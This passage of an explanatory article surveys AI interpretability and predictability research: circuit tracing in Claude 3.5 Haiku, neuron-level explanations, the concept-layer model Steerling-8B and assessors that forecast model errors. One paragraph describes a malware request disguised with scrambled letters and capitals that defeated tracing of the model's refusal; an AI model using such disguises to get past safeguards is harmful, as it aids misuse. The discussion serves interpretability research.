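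An addition problem shows the limits of such predictions. To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. As the graph implied, the last digit changed but the rough size did not. The new digit, 8, is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The trace correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it did not reliably predict the new digit.

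Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has since published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced a public software library for computing the graphs.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a formal threshold, and chose their published examples from the successes. They say that even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

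Part of the gap comes from the corrections that make the local model exact. They appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. Researchers can often work around them on ordinary text, but they can dominate the graph on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the request disguised by scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. This is a serious weakness for investigating misuse, because people trying to get round a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual prompts.

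Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

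The graphs also include only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, an investigator would need to know why the features for declining were inactive, but an ordinary graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

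### Testing a trace against the model

Researchers can check a graph by comparing the influence it predicts each feature has on the others with the effects of ablation in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put every effect in the right order. A feature's influence along all paths also predicted how much ablating it changed the model's output, much better than simpler measures such as the strength of the feature's activation.

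A stricter test compared the whole local replacement with the original model after the same disturbance. One layer later, the two had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they diverged substantially over further layers. A short piece of a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain. This limits tracing, because the route from a prompt to an answer passes through every layer.

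The interventions in the case studies are less demanding than these measurements. They usually suppress a whole cluster at once, at the layers where this has the greatest effect, and check only whether the results go in the expected direction. They also push features well below zero, which may put the model in states that training did not prepare it for. Because the experiment holds earlier layers fixed, some effects on other features are certain to match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

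A good test also needs a control, such as ablating an equal number of randomly chosen features. A stricter control for methods that interpret features is to apply them to an untrained network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, autoencoders, input attributions and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

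Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn partly different features if they start from different random weights. A bank that traced a refusal with one autoencoder might name a feature that the other doesn't contain. The refusal could still have a definite cause inside the model, but the features available to describe it would depend partly on the autoencoder's starting weights.

### The return to neurons

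Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model itself. They also leave no reconstruction error. The objection to using them was that a readable trace would need too many. When Ameisen and colleagues used only strongly active neurons as a baseline, transcoders did substantially better on all their measures.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with autoencoders put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of an MLP, where its neurons' activations have already been mixed together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with autoencoders by using a better attribution method, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear approximation that is exact for the given input.

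They tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, for example whether the open model Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". The measure $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. To score a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and compute

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit left, the circuit scores 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, which should destroy the behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, as good as with autoencoder features.

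Agreement is a narrow grammatical task with short, formulaic sentences, so a small circuit is less surprising for it than for a legal opinion. But Arora and colleagues also repeated the exercise with cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. So researchers can find the step through Texas without training a transcoder first.

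### How much of a model can its neurons explain?

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, went much further in an October 2026 essay. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. When he retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 percent. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron might handle many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more mixing of unrelated things.

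For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. Counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, he estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He argues that many of the apparent mixtures grew out of a single job. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, highlights another of the essay's findings, that autoencoders mostly rediscovered neurons the model already had.

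The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in use, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether it has a short description and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

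Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured neurons' contributions to the output in this way to revisit three old objections to interpreting models through individual neurons. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, held up better. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

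The most detailed measurements come from Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss (the error in its next-token predictions) rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a description of each, which another model used in three tests:

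| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
| Write new text that activates it | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of existing text |

Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95 percent less impressive. The description "American states" is too broad for a neuron that responds to Colorado, but it would still rule out most random passages. The simulation test is harder, although it covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best. It replaces the ablated neuron's activations with ones that a model guesses from the description, then measures what share of the recoverable performance returns. The writing test may be the most persuasive of the three,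 since the description has to work beyond the examples that the agents had collected.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. Goodfire's figure leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Across model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

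This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuit, which accounts for only one choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 have to support any output the model might produce next. A trace of one well-chosen question may be short even when a full account of the model is far too long to read.

### Predicting one neuron and predicting the model

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report drawing on MIT Technology Review, quotes one researcher calling it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University saw little more than a hunch in it, which left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate researchers understand less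 than 0.01 percent of what happens inside leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's "hunch" fairly described the language-model evidence in October, when it consisted mainly of preliminary audits. It is less fair after November's experiments, which used interventions and could have failed. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His figure has no agreed unit, but it is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because someone can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know what the neurons will do together.

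Goodfire's simulation test measured how well a simulation repaired the damage from ablating one neuron, with the real network still computing the rest. To predict an answer from descriptions alone, someone would have to simulate all the neurons that matter, and each layer would receive the previous layer's errors. If a circuit had 200 neurons and each description were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 were right would be about 1 in 28,000. The model might still work despite many of those errors, as it does without its weakest activations. But nobody knows which errors would matter on a new prompt, and the growing discrepancies in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model are a bad sign.

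Prediction also matters most for new prompts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it in use. Researchers describe a neuron based on text that they have seen activate it. An unfamiliar situation may activate familiar neurons in a combination that no one has studied, so the resulting behaviour could be surprising even if each description is correct.

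Internal features can sometimes predict a model's output a short distance ahead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when done at the line break, where the planning took place. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model hadn't planned one.

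## Can a model be built so that its outputs are traceable?

Circuit tracing and input attribution are attempts to identify which features a trained model uses. Another approach is to choose and name the features first, then train the model to compute its output from them.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020 as the "concept bottleneck model". The first part of the model converts an input into scores for a list of named concepts, and the second computes the output from those scores. If the second part is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the scores. For example, a bank's model could score applicants' letters for concepts such as "steady employment" and "high debts", then add up the weighted scores. To train it, the bank would need letters labelled with both the concepts and the correct decision.

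*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes training the second part on the true concept labels, on the first part's predictions, or together with the first part. The choice matters because the true labels are 0 or 1, while predictions are usually fractions, which can carry extra information. Suppose two applicants have equally steady jobs, but the model gives "steady employment" a score of 0.83 for the one in a rich area and 0.81 for the one in a poor area. The second part can learn to respond to this difference. A trace would then attribute a refusal to employment when it partly depended on the applicant's address.

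In concept leakage, a model's score for one concept also carries other information. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a classifier's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the classifier uses to predict that the person is male. Accurate concept scores don't rule out leakage, and the model's overall accuracy may not reveal it either. A model may be leaking if it is more accurate than the true concept labels should allow, which is how *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage. Leakage also makes a model harder to correct, because replacing a wrong concept score with the right one erases the extra information and may make the output worse.

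*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one existing design leaked strongly because its second part read information about the answer from fractional concept scores, while a new design showed no sign of leakage in the same tests. But a low leakage score doesn't always mean a design is traceable. Of four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one that scored near zero did so because it predicted the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts.

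### A concept layer for a language model

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company promised that any output could be traced to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to training data. Madsen and colleagues published a technical report on the model in June. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

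No existing list of concepts was broad enough for general text, so the company built one automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and the language model named the remaining groups. The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, including broad subjects, narrow technical topics and tones of writing. A smaller model trained on these labels then annotated about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

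Steerling-8B is an ordinary stack of network layers with a concept layer on top. For each token position, the stack produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual, which is whatever remains. The step from the hidden state to the logits is linear, so the logit of a token $y$ is also a sum:

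$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Each named concept has a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a direction $K_i$, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same quantities for the unnamed concepts. $W_y$ is the set of output weights for token $y$. In the finished model, each position uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given type of attribution, if its training produces models that meet five conditions, including their two for faithfulness (agreement and validity):

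| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling-8B is meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The attributed features are part of the computation that produces the output | The logits are computed from the concept layer |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance | Each logit is a sum, so removing a term has a known effect |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | The model trains on masked text and, briefly, with concepts artificially strengthened |
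| Interpretation | Each feature's description matches what it encodes | Training penalises wrong concept predictions |
| Coverage | The features account for a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Training discourages reliance on the residual |

A model with concept leakage fails the interpretation condition but can still meet the nativeness, agreement and validity conditions. In the bank's model, the contribution of "steady employment" would correctly predict the effect of changing that score, but its name would not show that the score also reflects the address.

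Fixing the library before training also avoids a problem with sparse autoencoders, which can learn different features each time they are trained. If Guide Labs retrained Steerling-8B, the new model would have the same named concepts, though it might rely on different ones to produce the same output.

### Suppressing one concept

Suppose Steerling-8B is choosing between "court" and "game" for the next word, with these invented contributions:

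| Contribution | Logit of "court" | Logit of "game" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept "legal proceedings" | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Concept "tennis" | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The attribution predicts that suppressing "legal proceedings" will lower the logit of "court" to 2.2 and raise the logit of "game" to 2.8. An investigator can check this by setting the concept's strength to zero and rerunning the last step, which gives exactly those values. If these were the only two possible words, the probability of "court" would fall from 82 to 35 percent.

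The investigator has to keep the residual at its original value. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so recalculating it would restore the suppressed contribution and leave the logits at 4.0 and 2.5. For the same reason, exactness alone is weak evidence that the concepts are good. If the library's directions were random, the contributions would still add up to the right logit, probably with a larger residual. The case for Steerling-8B therefore depends mainly on interpretation and coverage.

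### From one word to a passage

The exact prediction holds only for a single step. Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens that start blank. In Guide Labs' benchmark tests, it filled in the token it was most confident about, then ran the whole network again on the changed text. If suppressing a concept leads it to write "game" instead of "court", the hidden states for later words will change. The new concept strengths for those words depend on the non-linear layers below the concept layer, so the first trace can't predict them.

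Guide Labs' method for promoting a concept doesn't have an exact effect even on the first word, because it adds the concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers below the concept layer, and those layers process it non-linearly. Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that adding a single direction to an ordinary language model steered it towards four different tasks, depending on the direction's strength.

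Steerling-8B didn't respond reliably to this method after its main training run. About a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers promoted them. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of such interventions in training, so they trained the model further with interventions included. In scoring by another language model, the average for expressing the chosen concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the average for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

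An outside test was less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 patient descriptions to see whether it recognised which patients needed urgent attention. In the 200 cases a physician wrote, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. They then changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Setting them to zero worked best of the five strengths they tried, correcting 17 misses but spoiling 25 correct answers. Suppressing random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

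Some of these changes may be noise, because the model's answers seem to have been sampled at random. The model may also have been poorly suited to the task. Only about 8 percent of the concepts in the library concern medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe it as medical. Even so, knowing exactly how a concept affects the next token didn't give them a way to correct the model's judgement.

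### Tracing to the prompt and to training data

An investigator can trace Steerling-8B's output to the prompt by masking a word and seeing what changes. This test is less valid in most language models because blanks are unlike the data they were trained on. Steerling-8B was trained to restore random tokens that had been replaced with a mask marker, so masked prompts resemble its training data.

Madsen and colleagues define this trace as a removal score, but their software calculates it with Integrated Gradients, starting from the mask marker. Training covers only the two ends of the line from the marker to the actual token, since a token is either masked or present, never partly masked. Yet they describe the whole line as a path of states the model was trained on. Masking each token outright would meet the validity condition more clearly, but it would take a separate run for every token.

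The training-data trace is a similarity search. The software averages the hidden states for a passage of output, and a small network converts the average into the format used by an index of about 11 billion training passages. The search then returns the nearest matches. When Guide Labs searched for passages taken from the index itself, the right one was among the top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that the search works well, but not that the passages it finds contributed to the output.

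Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how an output would change if one example had been left out of training. For a training set of $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes the loss on the output by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_z,$$

where the two gradients show how the losses on the output and on the example change with the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with 8.4 billion parameters, $H$ has about $7 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers have to approximate its inverse, and the results can be unreliable for neural networks.

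A training text's similarity to an output can differ a lot from its influence on that output. If a thousand web pages state the same fact, a similarity search may return any of them, even though removing that page would hardly change the model. By contrast, a French page about cooking might have helped the model learn grammar and so influenced its French answer about tennis. Guide Labs originally said the trace would find the training data that "drove the output", but the technical report claims only that it finds similar data.

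### Do the named concepts explain the output?

Guide Labs tested whether people found its concepts meaningful. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words most characteristic of the passages labelled with it. Nine people then tried to name what the words in each list had in common. They reported a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses, a borderline one in 27 percent and an incoherent list in 17 percent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 or less for the names of related concepts.

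This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text. But the word lists came from the training data, not from the trained model, so the study can't show that the model uses its "tennis" direction to represent tennis. To check that, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare a sample of concept names with the tokens that each concept promotes most. The matches averaged 3.77 out of 5. A concept could still score well on this test and carry hidden information.

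To prevent leakage, Guide Labs initially trained the model with its output computed from the true concept labels instead of the model's predictions. The company had to phase this out because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. The finished model relies entirely on the fractional concept strengths it predicts, and fractional strengths made leakage possible in earlier designs. None of the company's four interpretability metrics tests for leakage directly. The closest one measures overlap between named and unnamed concepts, and it worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions.

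An auditor also can't tell from the coverage figure how much of an output has a readable explanation, because the figure counts unnamed contributions as well as named ones. Madsen and colleagues add the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions to a logit, ignoring their signs, and divide by the total size of the named, unnamed and residual contributions. Coverage averages 87.6 percent for the base model and 89.3 percent after instruction training. For "court" in the example above, it is $(2.4 + 1.1)/4.0$, or 87.5 percent, of which named concepts supply 60 points. If the named and unnamed totals were swapped, named concepts would supply only 27.5 points, but coverage would still be 87.5 percent.

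### The cost of building it in

Madsen and colleagues trained language models of various sizes with and without a concept layer. They concluded that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow, and that the interpretability metrics improve with more compute. The layer's share of the parameters certainly shrinks, from about 89 percent in the smallest model to 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

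The evidence on loss is more limited. The researchers say their runs cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for models with concepts differ by a factor of only about 31. Steerling-8B adds one point, at about 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. The fitted curves suggest that models with concepts improve faster than those without. The researchers attribute this to the large share of parameters that the library takes up in the smallest models.

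Guide Labs also compared the base Steerling-8B model with six open models of similar size, most of which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged 57.8. It beat two older models, LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but trailed the best, OLMo 2 7B, by almost 16 points. The gap in averages was wider after instruction training. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, and five comparable models averaged 45.4.

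The concept layer may account for little of this gap. The main training run included little mathematics or code, and it masked so much text in its later stages that scores on some knowledge and reasoning tests fell. To measure the layer's effect on performance properly, the company would need to compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that had no concept layer. Even then, the result might not apply to the strongest models, which are far more capable than Steerling-8B. Its base version solved only 8 percent of the problems on a standard mathematics benchmark.

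One drawback is the residual, which leaves some of the output unexplained. When the researchers trained a smaller model without it, accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell from about 36 to 31 percent, so they kept it. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the residual matters more during training than afterwards.

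### Making the connections readable

A concept layer at the top of a network leaves everything below it opaque. If Steerling-8B answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas, its trace might link the answer to a concept related to Texas, but it wouldn't show how that concept became active. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that certain attributions are reliable, not that people can understand the whole model.

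Researchers at OpenAI tried to make computation easier to follow by training language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each part of the network has few connections to trace (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). On a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model was using that circuit.

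*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an explanation based on one task may not hold for another. Researchers also have to work out what each part does, whereas Steerling-8B's concepts have names from the start.

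Sparse models might also help researchers understand existing models. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that convert each model's internal state into the other's. An investigator could then look for a circuit in the sparse model and test whether the ordinary model works the same way.

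## How is predictability measured?

To measure predictability, researchers collect forecasts of a model's results on a set of inputs, run the model and score the forecasts. The score depends on the forecaster as well as the model.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, express the definition from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* as a formula. Let $v$ be 1 if a future output is valid and 0 if it isn't, where "valid" can mean correct, safe or anything else worth predicting. A predictor $\hat p$ uses the information available so far, $H$, to estimate the probability that $v = 1$. In slightly simplified notation, the system's unpredictability is

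$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\bigl[S(\hat p(H),\, v)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ measures how far the forecast is from the result, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is a family of predictors that fit within a resource budget $b$. Unpredictability is the lowest expected error that any predictor in $\mathcal{F}_b$ can reach.

A larger budget can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged, so a model may be more predictable to its developer than to a customer. The measured value is only an upper limit, because nobody can try every predictor. If someone later finds a pattern in failures that had looked random, the model was more predictable than the earlier measurement suggested. Only a mathematical proof could rule out such a pattern.

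### Assessors and their scores

Most measurements use an assessor as the predictor. To build one, researchers run the model on thousands of questions, record which ones it gets right, and train a second model to predict those results from the questions.

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors. Its rules bar assessors from using the model's answers, so an assessor can reject a question before the model uses any computing power on it. Assessors may use the model's internal activations on the question, so internal features found by tracing could in principle improve assessors' forecasts. The assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested use only the question's text.

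The simplest measure of an assessor is the Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts $a(x_i)$ and the results $v_i$:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i) - v_i\bigr)^2.$$

The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, so a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the model is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An assessor given only the model's average accuracy, $q$, can forecast $q$ every time and get an average score of $q(1-q)$. This score is small for models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so Brier scores are hard to compare between models. Winkler's score rescales them so that always forecasting the average scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1.

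Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether events forecast at 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time.

### Why the more accurate model can be the less usable one

Suppose model A answers 90 percent of queries correctly, but nothing about a query indicates whether A will get it wrong. Model B answers 80 percent correctly, but its assessor can pick out a group of queries, 60 percent of the total, on which B is right 99 percent of the time. B is right about half the time on the rest.

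If a hospital can accept only one error per hundred answers, it can't use model A at all, because about a tenth of A's answers will be wrong however the hospital selects them. It can use model B for 60 percent of queries and send the rest to a doctor.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.106 |
| Winkler's score | 0 | 0.59 |
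| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Share of queries usable at 1% error | 0% | 60% |

Model A has a slightly better Brier score, even though its assessor has learned only the model's average accuracy. If $S$ in the formal definition is the Brier score, A counts as the more predictable of the two. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters, and a low unpredictability figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the model safely.

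For this reason, PredictaBoard's main metric is the one in the last row. Pacchiardi and colleagues reject the queries with the lowest forecasts until the error rate among the rest is within a stated tolerance. They call the share that remains the "predictably valid region". Which model is better depends on the tolerance. If the hospital could accept a 10 percent error rate, it could use model A for every query, and A would be the better choice.

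Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They trained 12 simple assessors for each model. Most assessors did about as well as guessing or as always forecasting the model's average accuracy. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.7 and a Winkler's score of about 0.15.

With a tolerance of 20 percent, the best pairs kept a good share of the questions, but this required little skill because the best model was already right 75 percent of the time. That share shrank sharply at 10 and 5 percent and was close to zero for every pair at stricter limits. None of these assessors would have been much use to the hospital. They did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning problems, where the best pairs were not the ones that had led on MMLU-Pro.

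These results may reflect the assessors as much as the models, because the assessors were standard classifiers working from numerical summaries of each question's text. Richer summaries improved the forecasts for the more accurate models but worsened them for the less accurate ones, which suggests that the failures of better models follow patterns an assessor can learn. But the patterns aren't always intuitive. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the most confident mistakes of one of the best pairs were mainly on short questions, many of which seemed easy.

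### Rating what a task demands

An assessor that learns from a question's wording may pick up clues that work only for one test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by describing each question in terms of what answering it demands.

The method uses 18 rubrics to rate each question, each with a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. For example, a puzzle about which As must be Es if all As are Bs and no Cs are Ds might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75 percent for a multiple-choice question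 with four options.

The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

To build a model's ability profile, Zhou and colleagues select, for each scale, the questions that don't rate higher on any other scale. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises, and define its ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the model's average accuracy but should leave its ability score roughly unchanged.

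Comparing a model's profile with a question's demands gives a rough forecast. If the model has an ability of 2 on a scale where the question demands 4, it will probably fail. For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 language models, using the 19 ratings as input. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings (numerical representations of words) and with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They tested all three on familiar tasks, then on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. The calibration error, in brackets, is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates.

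| Test questions from | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as in training | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, assessors using the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but their forecasts were better calibrated. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training an assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. The advantage in accuracy appeared on new benchmarks, where the demand ratings kept most of their predictive power while the word embeddings did worse than guessing.

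Even so, the forecasts became less reliable as the questions became less familiar. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about deep learning typically hold only within closely related settings, and this limitation still partly applies to the general scales. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models, which matters more for the stronger models released since.

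Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports that the method's forecasts are about 88 percent accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. An AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks questions, not how often its forecasts are right. It also does not show how many questions would remain under a 1 percent error limit.

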